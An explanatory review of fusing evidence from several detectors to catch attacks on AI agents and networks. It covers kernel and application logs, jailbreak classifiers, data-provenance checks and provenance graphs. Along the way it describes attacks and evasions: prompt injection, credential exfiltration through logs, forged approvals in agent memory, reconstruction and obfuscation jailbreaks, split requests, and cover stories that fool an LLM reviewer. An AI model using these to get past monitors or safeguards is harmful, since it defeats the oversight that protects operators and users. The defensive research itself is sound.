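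Evidence from different logs can be hard to put in time order. In *An IDS Alert Fusion Approach Based on Happened Before Relation*, Xu, Wu and Tang point out that sorting alerts by when a system detected or created them can hide their real order, and they propose using the relation "happened before" instead. In the example, a detector that sorted the alerts wrongly might clear an attack because the send appeared to come first.

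Data is harder to trace if the agent rewrites or encodes it. If four of the ten attacks encoded the secret and the detector searched only for an exact copy, adding the third condition would reduce the TPR from 100% to 60%. Knowing where the data came from is also not enough without knowing what was authorised, as Zhang and colleagues' system showed when it disrupted benign tasks.

Whether an action was authorised often depends on evidence from another layer. The system calls may show that a file went to an outside server, while the user's request shows whether that was the purpose of the task. The request may also be vague. "Back up my work" permits copying files but doesn't specify which files or where they may go.

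Some systems search for the events behind the alerts instead of scoring the alerts directly. *Model-based Intrusion Assessment in Common Lisp* (Goldman and Harp, 2009) describes Scyllarus, which takes reports from intrusion detection systems around a network and looks for events that explain them. It links possible causes to reports in a network of qualitative probabilities, so it doesn't need exact figures.

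### Objections to likelihood ratios

To use a likelihood ratio, a team has to know how often each combination of evidence occurs in attacks and in benign traffic. Even Chair and Varshney's simpler rule requires the detectors' error rates, which *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* says are not readily available in practice. The paper proposes a system that estimates them from its own combined results. In security, this system would count an attack that every detector misses as benign, so the detectors would appear to miss fewer attacks than they do.

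Benign traffic is plentiful, but the combinations that matter may be rare in it. The ratio of 1,000 in the example is based on only ten benign sessions that contain both acts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 540 to 2,100, even if the team knows that every attack contains both. If the sample had contained no such benign sessions, the estimated ratio would have been infinite.

Attacks are usually even scarcer, and the number of possible verdict combinations doubles with each added detector. Barreno and colleagues could compute the optimal rules for 20 detectors in under a minute, but 20 detectors can produce more than a million combinations, most of which would never appear in a realistic sample of attacks.

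Rao (1996) showed in *Distributed Decision Fusion Using Empirical Estimation* that a system can learn an optimal fusion rule from enough examples without knowing the detectors' error rates. With fewer examples, a learned rule can fit chance patterns, as the weights in Le and colleagues' test of language models may have done. Abdelkader and colleagues warn that good results in training do not establish the false positive rate for a new set of sensors.

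Even with a small sample, the simplest rules are not always best. In *Boolean Combination of Classifiers in the ROC Space*, Khreich, Granger and colleagues (2010) report that combinations chosen from data performed significantly better than AND and OR, especially when the training data was limited and imbalanced. A team can also estimate fewer quantities by treating most evidence as independent and measuring only the few dependencies it expects to matter.

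Likelihood ratios are estimated from a sample of attacks, so they can become wrong when attackers adapt, even if the sample is large. If nine out of ten attackers learned to split the read and the send between unrelated sessions, the joint ratio at the first company would fall from 1,000 to 100. The rule would catch a tenth of the attacks, and the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 50% to 9%.

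Attackers can also exploit a rule that treats some detector outputs as evidence that no attack is occurring. In the earlier example, both weak detectors firing gives a ratio of 36, but the strong detector's silence reduces it to 3.6. An attacker who knows how to evade the strong detector can therefore also partly offset the weak detectors' alarms. In Barreno and colleagues' example, an attacker who had set off neither detector could reduce the ratio from 2 to 0.4 by deliberately setting off the second.

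A union does not have this weakness, because no detector can cancel another's alarm. A team can give a fused detector some of the same protection by limiting how much one detector's silence can reduce suspicion and by ruling out combinations in which an extra alarm lowers suspicion. The fused detector will then be less than optimal for the attacks in the sample, but harder to manipulate.

An attacker may also be able to obscure all the evidence at once. Abdelkader and colleagues model several listeners working together to detect a covert radio transmitter. Without interference, adding listeners made the transmitter easier to detect. When a jammer helped the transmitter and both had enough power, extra listeners made almost no difference, whether they pooled verdicts or signal strengths.

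### Dempster–Shafer theory

Dempster–Shafer theory is an alternative for teams that lack reliable probabilities. It lets a detector assign part of its belief to a set of possibilities it can't tell apart. For example, a detector that fires might assign 0.6 to "attack" and 0.4 to "attack or benign". If two independent detectors both do so, Dempster's rule leaves 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, on "attack or benign" and assigns the remaining 0.84 to "attack".

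The calculation does not use the base rate, so this belief of 0.84 is not the chance of an attack. If attacks are rare, most alarms with that belief could still be false. The numbers may be more useful for deciding which alarms to examine first. *Prioritizing Intrusion Analysis Using Dempster-Shafer Theory* is about this use, and it also considers how to represent each sensor's trustworthiness.

The theory's best-known problem is how it handles conflicting evidence. Lotfi Zadeh gave a medical example in 1979, and the same problem can arise in security. Suppose two detectors assign belief to possible reasons a server sent out a large file. One assigns 0.99 to theft, the other assigns 0.99 to a backup, and each assigns the remaining 0.01 to a configuration error. Dempster's rule discards the combinations on which they disagree and rescales what is left, so it assigns a belief of 1 to a configuration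 error, even though both detectors gave it only 0.01.

Multiplying ordinary probabilities would give the same answer, because each detector has completely ruled out the other's main explanation. A common remedy is to discount each detector by moving some of its belief to "unknown". Moving 10% for each detector gives a combined belief of about 0.47 for theft, 0.47 for a backup, 0.01 for a configuration error and 0.05 for unknown. An analyst can then see that the detectors conflict.

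Discounting does not account for dependence between sources. Dempster's rule assumes that its sources are independent. If the beliefs assigned to a read and to a send were each the same at both companies in the earlier example, the combined belief would also be the same, even though the two acts together are rare in one company's benign sessions and routine in the other's.

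## Does fusion across layers work in practice?

Fusion improved detection in most published tests, but the gain varied a lot with the detector, the attack and how reliably the system could link records across layers.

### Two views of the same session

King and colleagues recorded 4,047 sessions of a coding agent, each in its own isolated container. For every session they kept the tool descriptions, the conversation with its tool calls, and a log of system calls averaging about 3,500 entries. The attacks included tampered tools, instructions planted in files and web pages, and harmful requests from the user. A session counted as an attack only if the records showed that the attack had taken effect, which left 1,358 attack sessions, or 37% of those scored.

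Ten detectors each received three views of the sessions. The application view covers the prompt, the tool descriptions and the tool calls. The kernel view covers the system calls, which the core of the operating system handles. The combined view includes both. Four detectors work from the 86 numbers described earlier, three are general language models used as judges, and three are small language models fine-tuned for the task.

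When the detectors had seen examples of every kind of attack, the combined view was best for all ten, with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.99. King and colleagues then tested each detector on attack families absent from its training data and examples.

| Detector | Application view, AUROC | Kernel view, AUROC | Combined view, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
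| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

The combined view beat the application view for every detector, and each difference was statistically clear. It also beat the kernel view for seven detectors, but the difference was statistically clear for only four of them. The study is strong evidence for collecting system calls, which most agent defences ignore, and weaker evidence that combining both layers beats using the better one alone.

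Two of the three exceptions are small enough to be chance. The third is too large for that, and it shows that extra evidence can make a learned detector worse. Llama's AUROC fell from 0.922 to 0.791 when it also received the application evidence. King and colleagues suggest that it overfitted to that text, and that the smallest model lacked the capacity to use it. They tested neither explanation, and they trained each model only once per view and test.

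### Which layer holds the evidence

The gain varies widely between kinds of attack. The next table gives the mean AUROC of the ten detectors on three of the twelve kinds of attack, all of which the detectors had seen in training or examples.

| Attack | Application view | Kernel view | Combined view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent exfiltration through logs | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Retrieval reference injection | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
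| Preference manipulation | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In silent exfiltration, a tool reads a credential and writes it to a log. Neither act appears in the conversation, so nearly all the evidence is in the kernel view. Retrieval reference injection manipulates text in a document that the agent retrieves. This produces no distinctive system calls, so nearly all the evidence is in the text. A team that monitored only one layer would do badly at detecting one of these attacks.

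Preference manipulation, which steers the agent's choices, is the only kind of attack that neither layer detected well alone. Adding two weak but independent signals would explain part of the improvement. If the two layers' scores were independent and normally distributed, their sum would have an AUROC of about 0.76. The measured 0.834 is higher, which suggests that the detectors also learned something from how the layers relate. But this comparison uses only 29 attacks and 60 benign sessions.

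The detectors mostly used totals, such as how many programs a session started and how many addresses it contacted, and did not trace a secret from a file to the network. Four other detectors that used raw system calls had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 on unfamiliar attacks, while a model that used a summary of the counts reached 0.84. Typical attack and benign sessions had nearly the same totals, and most of the difference was in extreme sessions.

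Fusion also cannot recover what neither layer records. King and colleagues list three such cases: messages hidden in spacing, signals sent through the timing of calls, and tools that change only the content they return.

### From AUROC to false alarms

A team can't work out how many false alarms to expect from an AUROC of 0.85 alone. For sessions with tampered tools, King and colleagues also published error rates at specific thresholds, again for familiar attacks. XGBoost with the combined view caught 92.2% of the attacks at an FPR of 3.8%. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, about 2% of the detector's alarms would be real. With a threshold that kept the FPR below 1%, it caught 86.2% of the attacks, and about 9% of its alarms would be real at the same attack rate.

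A detector's AUROC may be a poor guide to its performance at a particular threshold. For example, Qwen3-80B caught 73% of the same attacks at an FPR of 7.3%, but less than 1% when the FPR could not exceed 5%. It had given many sessions the same score, so no threshold produced a result between those two.

King and colleagues compared their detectors with Cisco's scanner for agent tools, which searches tool descriptions for known patterns. They did not test a union, but they published how often the two caught the same attacks, which is enough to calculate the effect of adding the scanner to XGBoost.

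| Detector | Attacks caught (of 731) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco scanner | 116 | 16.3% |
| XGBoost, combined view | 674 | 3.8% |
| Union of the two | 682 | at least 16.3% |
| XGBoost with a lower threshold | 684 | 4.9% |

Adding the scanner would catch 8 more attacks but raise the false positive rate by at least 12.5 percentage points. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, the union would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 11,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering XGBoost's threshold catches slightly more attacks than the union with less than a third of the false alarms, although the researchers chose that threshold on the test data. The scanner did badly partly because 52 of the 82 malicious tool designs left the descriptions unchanged.

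They also tried Falco, an open-source program that applies rules to system calls. Its default rules flagged every session, benign or malicious, because they classify ordinary agent behaviour, such as starting a command shell, as suspicious. Any union that included Falco with these rules would also flag every session.

None of this settles whether fusion beats a union of good detectors, one for each layer. Nobody has published that comparison for these sessions. It would need an application detector and a kernel detector with carefully chosen thresholds.

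### Moving to another agent

All the original sessions came from one agent program, so the detectors might have learned patterns specific to it. King and colleagues checked this with 592 sessions from a different model in a different program. They trained or prompted four detectors on the original sessions and tested them on the same kinds of attack in the new ones.

Three of the four models still worked, with average AUROCs of 0.842 for XGBoost, 0.849 for Llama and 0.998 for Qwen3-80B. For attacks that inject commands, XGBoost scored 0.464 with the application view alone, 0.618 with the kernel view alone and 0.941 with both, the largest benefit of fusion in the study.

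TabPFN averaged 0.662 and did worse than guessing on two of the five attack families. The researchers traced the failure to one of the 86 numbers, the count of files in the computer's temporary folder. The original program always created files there, while the new one kept its results in memory, so the count was zero in 57% of the new sessions. TabPFN's training data contained no zeros, and it handled them incorrectly. A team that changes its agent software should therefore retest its detectors even if the attacks stay the same.

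### Fusing the logs of a whole company

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested fusion on a simulated company with 200 people and 35 kinds of log. The logs cover five layers, from laptops and logins to the programs in data centres. The simulation includes 26 kinds of attack and a lot of legitimate activity that resembles them. Canale measured recall with a limit of ten false positives a day, a measure closer to what a security team needs than AUROC is.

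The system fuses suspicious events in three steps. It first gives each event a weight w that depends on how often its rule fires. In the recommended version:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here s is the event's score and f is the number of times the rule fires per day. A score of 0.9 from a rule that fires once a day gives a weight of 0.82, while the same score from a rule that fires 90 times a day gives 0.09.

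The system then updates the risk r of the person, device or program concerned:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

This has the same form as the formula for a union of independent detectors, but it uses degrees of suspicion instead of verdicts. The risk halves every six hours if nothing else happens.

Finally, the system passes 40% of the weight to anything linked to that person, device or program. Suppose a laptop and its owner's account each have one event with a weight of 0.65. Neither reaches the alarm threshold of 0.7 alone. Because they are linked, each receives 0.26 from the other, and its risk rises to 0.74. The system does not pass risk through anything with more than 150 links, because a busy shared server would otherwise raise the risk of everything linked to it.

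| Method | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|
| Add up the scores | 2% |
| Combine the scores without rarity weights | 10% |
| Combine the scores with rarity weights | 49% |
| Tuned rules, without fusion | 52% |
| Tuned rules, fused with rarity weights | 63% |
| Tuned rules, fused with rarity weights and links | 71% |

Some of the extra detections come from better rules and some from fusion. To isolate the effect of the links, Canale kept the rules and attacks the same and only stopped risk from passing along the links. Recall on attacks that crossed two or more layers fell from 0.81 to 0.62, while recall on single-layer attacks fell only from 0.66 to 0.63. The links therefore helped mainly when the evidence was spread across layers.

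The links also created more work for analysts. At their normal settings, the version with links raised 19 false positives a day, compared with 11 for the version without them. Analysts had to open 4.3 case files per detected attack instead of 2.2, because one attack raised alarms about everything it touched.

Losing the links by accident was also harmful. Without the inventory that records who owns each device, the system treated a person's laptop and account as two unrelated suspects, each with half the evidence, and false positives rose by 64%. More layers did not always help. Removing the logs from running programs cut one version's recall from 0.72 to 0.28, but removing the monitoring logs, which made up 14% of all events, had no measurable effect.

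These are best-case results, since the simulated company recorded every layer and every link. Even so, recall with tuned rules and links fell from 0.97 to 0.30 on kinds of attack that Canale added after tuning the rules. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which have only one kind of log and no table of owners, the methods found the attackers only once when limited to 100 false positives a day. On recorded activity from a real computer, fusion with links detected all three labelled attacks, but with 109 false positives a day.

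Canale also had a language model review the fused alarms. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed every alarm for 31% to 44% of the attacks that fusion had found. A safer design sent the riskiest alarms straight to analysts and let the model decide only the rest. With Gemini 4 as the model, that design kept alarms for 61% of all attacks, with 5.8 false positives a day. The model dismissed none of the detected attacks in the first three simulations and four in the next three.

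### Judging the question and the answer together

Fusion can also mean giving one detector more context. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to bypass that defence.

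Compositional attacks include reconstruction and obfuscation attacks. In a reconstruction attack, the user hides the pieces of a harmful question in separate parts of a computer program, then asks the model to assemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looks harmless to a classifier that checks it without the prompt.

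Anthropic's new classifier reads the prompt and then checks the answer in that context as the model writes it. The researchers gave the whole exchange to the classifier that had read only prompts, without training it specially for this. They compared the two systems at thresholds that refused 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, and paid people to attack both. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

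| Defence | Attack queries | Serious failures | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |

The new system failed half as often, but 15 failures are too few to be sure it is better. If both systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about a quarter of the time. The new system also used a larger model to check answers, so the wider view may not account for the whole improvement. The new system needed about 50% more computing power.

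Cunningham and colleagues then reduced that overhead with a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and sends about 10% to a larger one. Together with newer models and other optimisations, the cascade cut computation by a factor of 5.4, and the failure rate stayed at about 8.8 per million queries.

The final version also fuses evidence from two layers. A simple probe reads the model's internal activations during every exchange. If an exchange looks suspicious, the system combines the probe's score with that of a separate text classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the original version. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks, so this rate is not exactly an FPR, but it is the best evidence here that a fused detector can run with few false alarms. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found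 a single method that got detailed answers to all the dangerous questions.

### Tracking where data came from and who approved its use

Zhang and colleagues take a different approach in AGATE, the system whose trouble with benign file tasks came up earlier. It uses fixed rules to connect an action to its authorisation and to the origin of the data it carries:

1. Before the session, the operator lists the permitted tools, the protected files and the trusted destinations.
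2. Whenever the agent reads a file, a web page or a tool's result, AGATE stores its location and fingerprints of short stretches of text, each 12 characters long.
3. When the agent proposes an action that crosses a protected boundary, AGATE checks whether the operator's list or a current approval covers it. By default, a user's approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses. It applies only to that session and to the exact arguments approved.
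4. AGATE compares the outgoing data with the stored fingerprints. If the data came from a source that may not send to that destination, it refuses the action, even if the tool itself is permitted.

In the earlier example of a credential copied into a public DNS record, the DNS tool might be permitted, but the value would match the file the agent had just read. If a policy kept that file's contents inside the company, AGATE would refuse the update. This is how the design should work, but Zhang and colleagues ran that attack only without AGATE.

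Approvals must come from the software that runs the agent, so text cannot create one. In one test, an attacker had written in the agent's memory file that the user approved all refunds. The operator's list of permitted tools was empty, so AGATE refused the refund as unauthorised. If the operator had permitted the refund tool in general, the attacker would not have needed the forged approval, and only the data check could have stopped the refund.

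The data check causes most of the false alarms for ordinary users. Of the eight refusals in the benign file tasks, five were for legitimate reuse of text, two came from matching file names, and only one correctly applied the policy. An earlier version also refused four harmless commands because their descriptions repeated recently read text. Checking only the fields that send data removed those four refusals, but it does not help when a task has a legitimate reason to send text the agent has read.

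It is unclear how much protection AGATE adds. Agents made the call the attacker wanted in all 12 business scenarios on a platform where AGATE could only record its findings, but in only two on a platform where it could refuse calls, and one of those two was a legitimate message. The platforms also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate AGATE's effect.

### Following a sequence of actions

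*ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes a detector that looks for the stages of an attack in their typical order. It assigns each tool call to one of six stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, movement to other systems, and exfiltration.

The detector first describes each call with 20 numbers representing features such as whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its arguments are and whether it passes on earlier data. It then uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model for sequences, to find the most likely stages behind the calls, since the stages are not directly visible. The model combines the probabilities of moving from each stage to the next with the probabilities of what calls look like at each stage. Finally, five rules check the last ten calls for suspicious patterns, such as a sensitive read followed within five calls by sending the data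 out.

In the designers' example of bank fraud, an agent checks the balance, lists the payees, adds a new payee and transfers money. ChainWatch would assign these calls to stages 1, 2, 4 and 6. The jump from stage 2 to stage 4 would trigger a warning, and the transfer would trigger a rule that blocks it.

The same four calls occur when a customer pays a new plumber, so their order cannot distinguish that payment from an attack without evidence about who chose the payee. The model has no separate state for ordinary work, so it must assign every call to a stage of an attack. An attacker who knows the rules could insert six harmless calls between reading the data and sending it.

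Narayan and colleagues have designed ChainWatch but not yet built it. They worked through five known attacks by hand, but have not measured how many attacks it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. They expect at least one rule, which looks for sensitive data moving between servers, to flag some legitimate business tasks.

A simpler method skips the stages and has a small language model judge each new request together with the earlier ones. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a 2026 ICLR paper, tests this on harmful goals that attackers split into innocent-looking requests. Someone might ask for a list of a company's staff, then for an email in the style of its IT department, then for a copy of its login page. Each request has innocent uses, but the third would give the monitor good reason to stop the session.

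The study's dataset contains 4,634 tasks, including agent tasks, questions and image requests. Without a monitor, the split attacks succeeded 87% of the time on GPT-4o. The best small monitor stopped 93% of attacks and outperformed stronger models used as monitors. It also cut costs by 90% and delays by half, and it remained effective when attackers mixed in many unrelated tasks.

A 93% success rate is useful only if the monitor rarely stops harmless sessions, and false alarms add up over repeated checks. Pramod and colleagues' whole-conversation monitor caught a similar share of split attacks, but with a false positive rate of up to 10%. Rereading the whole session after each request also takes more computation as the session grows. Over 50 equally long requests, a monitor that doesn't reuse earlier computation processes 1,275 requests' worth of text instead of 50.

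### Looking for dangerous combinations

A team can also define dangerous combinations of abilities. *Unsafe Only in Combination*, an ICML 2026 paper, does this with CAPSPLIT-IB, an "interaction-barrier shield". The paper's main example is the combination Willison warned about: a message from an untrusted sender, a private database and a tool that sends data out.

The researchers first measure how risk changes with the combination. They create matched versions of the same task with different abilities present, and check whether attacks succeed more often with all of them than the separate risks would predict. The shield represents each dangerous combination as a hyperedge, a link that can join three or more things at once, and gives it a weight. When a tool call would complete such a combination, the shield looks for the least costly change that makes the call safe. For example, it might remove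 the private data from an email rather than stop the agent from sending any email. (That example is invented.)

Across three sets of agent tasks, attacks succeeded 27.03% of the time without a defence and 1.18% with the shield. The researchers report that the shield disrupted useful work less than defences based on data flow. How much it disrupts work depends on how often legitimate tasks need the same combination of abilities. A customer service agent that reads a complaint, looks up an order and replies uses all three abilities in almost every session.

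Checking every possible combination quickly becomes impractical. N tools allow N^k ordered sequences of k steps, so 100 tools allow 100 million four-step sequences. If neither order nor repetition matters, there are fewer, but still too many to review by hand.

| Tools or skills | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3.9 million |
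| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | 41 billion |

False alarms add up across combinations just as they do across detectors, so computing power is only part of the problem. A check with an FPR of 0.01% would raise about 16 false alarms on the 161,700 groups of three.

Checking only pairs would miss some dependencies. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) reports that 42.6% of real agent sessions with several tools contained dependencies that a network of pairs cannot represent, such as a step that needs two earlier results at once. The paper also proves that one general problem about the smallest unsafe combinations is coNP-complete, which means no known method solves it quickly in every case. Working out what a given set of tools can achieve together is much easier, so a team can check the tools an agent has even if it can't review every combination in a marketplace.

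*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a list of permitted destinations to each piece of data. When an agent combines several pieces, the result may go only to destinations that appear on all their lists. Suppose a confidential report may go to the screen or to internal email, while a public web page may go anywhere. A summary of both may then go only to the screen or to internal email, however many tools the agent used to write it. This rule doesn't require a list of combinations or known attacks, but it works only if the destination lists are correct and the system can observe the data moving.

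### Missing links, delay and privacy

Every method here depends on knowing which records belong together. King and colleagues could match system calls to sessions with certainty because each agent ran in its own container. Agents built into a code editor, or running directly on a shared machine, don't have that boundary. Some effects also occur too late to record. In one of Zhang and colleagues' earlier tests, something changed about 25 seconds after a tool had finished, and the system recorded no event for it.

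An attacker may also forge the context that makes an action look legitimate. In Canale's tests, attackers wrote cover stories into fields they controlled, such as a note that the operations team had approved a debugging program. Without any cover story, a small language model that reviewed the alarms dismissed 19 of 46 attacks. Of the other 27, it dismissed 22% after the attacker's first attempt at a cover story and 56% within eight attempts. A fused detector should therefore give less weight to evidence that the attacker can write.

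Waiting for more evidence delays detection and can cause more false alarms. King and colleagues scored sessions only after they had ended, when the data might already have left. AGATE decides before each action, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long that takes. Detecting slow attacks requires a longer memory, which links more unrelated events. When Canale increased the risk score's half-life from one hour to 24, false positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

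Fusion also brings together records that a company might otherwise keep apart, such as employees' prompts, the files they open and the addresses they contact. Removing identifying details offers some privacy protection but also removes evidence. King and colleagues replaced most of the network addresses and temporary file names in the system call summaries with placeholders. Even after they retrained Llama on the redacted records, its AUROC on unfamiliar attacks fell from 0.922 to 0.759.

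## What have other security fields learned about combining detectors?

Intrusion detection, malware scanning, program analysis and biometrics have combined detectors for decades. Each field has found cases where a plain union adds many errors. Most have also found that counting, weighting or linking the evidence works better.

### Joining alarms into attack scenarios

Companies that ran several intrusion detection systems soon had more alarms than anyone could read, many of them about the same event. Valdes and Skinner, in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, describe a 2001 system that compares each new alert with existing groups of alerts and adds it to the most similar group. If no group is similar enough, the alert starts a new one. The similarity is a weighted average:

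similarity = Σ Eⱼ × simⱼ / Σ Eⱼ

Here simⱼ is how well the alert and the group match on feature j, such as the source address, the target or the time, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight Eⱼ is how strongly that feature should match if the two are related, and it depends on the situation. Suppose someone probes a server and then floods it with connection requests. Attackers often fake the source address in a flood, so a mismatch there means little. With invented weights of 1 for the target, 0.5 for the time and 0.1 for the source, if the target and time match fully and the source doesn't match at all, the similarity is 1.5/1.6, or 0.94. If the source also had a weight of 1, the similarity would be 0.60. An operator can also set a minimum match for any feature, and an alert that falls below it can't join the group however well the other features match.

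The system applies this comparison in three passes. It groups repeated alerts from one detector, then alerts from different detectors about the same incident, and finally alerts about different stages of an attack. In a simulated online shop, a 15-minute attack was hidden among more than 1,000 alerts, most of them caused by permitted file uploads. The first pass reduced them to about 60. The last pass joined the stages of the attack into one report, including the steps the attacker took from a machine inside the network.

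The system combined 4,439 alerts from three weeks of live traffic into 604 groups. One group linked ten alerts from a slow scan of 11 machines, run from two similar addresses over six days. Each alert covered only a few connection attempts to one machine, so the scan was visible only in the group.

Grouping alerts leaves less to read, but a group of false alarms is still a false alarm. Valdes and Skinner give no figure for how often the system grouped unrelated alerts. Their earlier work, by contrast, changed what the detectors reported by letting one detector inform another. If a monitor had information that a service had crashed, failed connections to it no longer raised alarms, while failed connections to a service that had never existed were treated as more suspicious.

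Another method links alerts by cause. For each type of attack, an expert writes down what it requires and what it makes possible. The system links two alerts if the earlier attack makes possible something the later one requires. For example, a scan finds a vulnerable service, an attack on that service gives the attacker control of the machine, and that control lets the attacker install software there.

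The method's developers tested it on recordings of two staged attacks, each captured at the edge of a network and inside it. They discarded every alert that had no link to another.

| Recording | Alerts before and after | Share of alerts that were false, before and after | Attack actions detected, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attack, edge | 891 → 57 | 94% → 5% | 51 → 50 (of 89) |
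| Simple attack, inside | 922 → 44 | 95% → 7% | 37 → 36 (of 60) |
| Careful attack, edge | 425 → 5 | 99% → 40% | 4 → 3 (of 7) |
| Careful attack, inside | 489 → 13 | 97% → 23% | 12 → 10 (of 15) |

Few false alarms happened to fit into a sequence, so requiring alerts to be linked removed nearly all of them. This requirement is stricter than an AND rule because two alerts count only if one could have led to the other. But the method also discarded alerts triggered by the attacker's ordinary remote logins, because those logins looked the same as a legitimate user's. Discarding unlinked alerts would also hide any single-step attack.

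Ning, Xu and colleagues point out in *Building Attack Scenarios through Integration of Complementary Alert Correlation Methods* that all alert correlation methods perform poorly when the underlying detectors miss critical attacks. If every part of a compositional attack passes as harmless, the correlator has no alarms to link. A team could lower its detectors' thresholds so that weak signals reach the correlator, or it could record ordinary events as well as alarms.

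### Following cause and effect through a computer

A provenance graph records system events. Its nodes are programs, files and network connections, and each edge is an event, such as a program reading a file. If a browser downloads a file that then runs as a program and opens a connection, the graph contains a path from the download to the connection.

*HOLMES* (2018) describes a system that follows suspicious flows of information through such a graph and matches them to the stages of a long, targeted intrusion. The system summarizes the attacker's steps while the attack is under way. The paper reports high precision and few false alarms in tests on nine such intrusions.

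A graph can also help rank alarms from other detectors. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) traces the events before and after each alarm and scores the chain by how unusual its events are for that company. An administrator's script may set off the same rule as an attacker's, but the chain of events around the administrator's script has probably occurred at the company many times.

On 364 alarms at a research laboratory, *NODOZE* consistently ranked the true ones above the false ones. The researchers estimate that a cutoff on its score would remove 84% of the false alarms and save analysts more than 90 hours a week. However, like alert correlation, *NODOZE* starts from existing alarms, so it can't find an attack that raised none.

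Tracing can also take over a minute per alarm, and a large customer may face tens of millions of alarms a day, according to *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024). At one minute each, ten million alarms a day would require about 7,000 processes running continuously.

### Three views of one graph

More recent systems search the graph for attacks without needing an alarm first, some by scoring nodes and others by scoring edges. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) plotted the scores from one detector of each kind and found that no malicious node scored high on both. An AND rule would therefore have missed every malicious node at the thresholds in their plot.

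Their own system, ProvFusion, gives every node three scores. The attribute score measures how much the node's file path or command line differs from those in benign data. The structure score ignores names and measures how unusual the node's pattern of connections is. For the causal score, a model predicts what kind of event should link each pair of nodes, and a node scores high if one of its events is very unexpected.

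ProvFusion converts each of a node's three scores to its percentile among the scores in a benign sample, so that the three are comparable. It then applies seven detectors. Three use one score each, two combine the node's two highest scores, and two combine all three. Each detector's threshold is the highest value that any benign node in the sample reached. ProvFusion flags a node if at least four of the seven detectors flag it.

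Yang and colleagues tested it on six recordings from two exercises in which a team attacked computers in ordinary use. The next table adds up their results. The figures for the union are minimums because the overlap between the detectors is not published.

| Rule | Malicious nodes found (of 491) | Benign nodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute score | 59 | 2,625 |
| Structure score | 19 | 4,773 |
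| Causal score | 145 | 121 |
| Sum of the two highest scores | 153 | 85 |
| Sum of all three scores | 169 | 2,933 |
| Union of the seven detectors | at least 204 | at least 8,324 |
| At least four of the seven (ProvFusion) | 149 | 37 |

The union finds more malicious nodes than ProvFusion, but it raises more than 200 times as many false alarms. ProvFusion finds only four more malicious nodes than the causal score alone, but it raises precision from 55% to 80%, even though only about one node in 13,000 is malicious.

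Summing all three scores raised far more false alarms than summing the two highest, mostly on one Android recording. Yang and colleagues also tested the detectors in groups. Those using one score found 19 malicious nodes with 16 false alarms, those using two found 156 with 89, and those using all three found 202 with 6,065. These results are only a rough guide because, judging by the figures, the groups did not all use the same voting rule.

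Removing a detector from a union can't increase its false alarms. Removing any of ProvFusion's three scores did:

| Scores used | Malicious nodes found | Benign nodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 149 | 37 |
| Without attribute | 138 | 341 |
| Without structure | 102 | 54 |
| Without causal | 48 | 1,040 |

A view can therefore lower the false alarm rate by providing evidence that a node is ordinary. A new file path after a software update looks suspicious by its name, but the file's connections and events are often normal, so too few detectors flag it to raise an alarm. A union would still raise one, because it needs only one detector to flag the file.

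The choice of views matters as much as the decision to combine them. Yang and colleagues also combined the scores of two existing systems, Magic (which scores nodes) and Velox (which scores edges). Velox alone found 43 malicious nodes with 819 false alarms, while the combination found 49 with 1,541. Magic alone had flagged more than a million benign nodes, so its scores added mostly noise. Even so, the combination detected 12 of the 14 attacks in these recordings, compared with 10 for Velox.

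ProvFusion missed 70% of the malicious nodes but detected 13 of the 14 attacks, because an attack counted as detected if the system flagged at least one of its nodes. This measure is reasonable when an analyst can follow the graph from one node to the rest, but it can overrate a noisy detector, which may flag one of an attack's nodes by chance. Magic, for example, flagged about 40% of all benign nodes in one recording.

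One of the malicious nodes in the attack that ProvFusion missed looked unusual in all three views, with percentiles of 0.983, 0.984 and 0.988, but its combined score was slightly below the threshold. Yang and colleagues say that a looser threshold might have caught it but would also have raised more false alarms.

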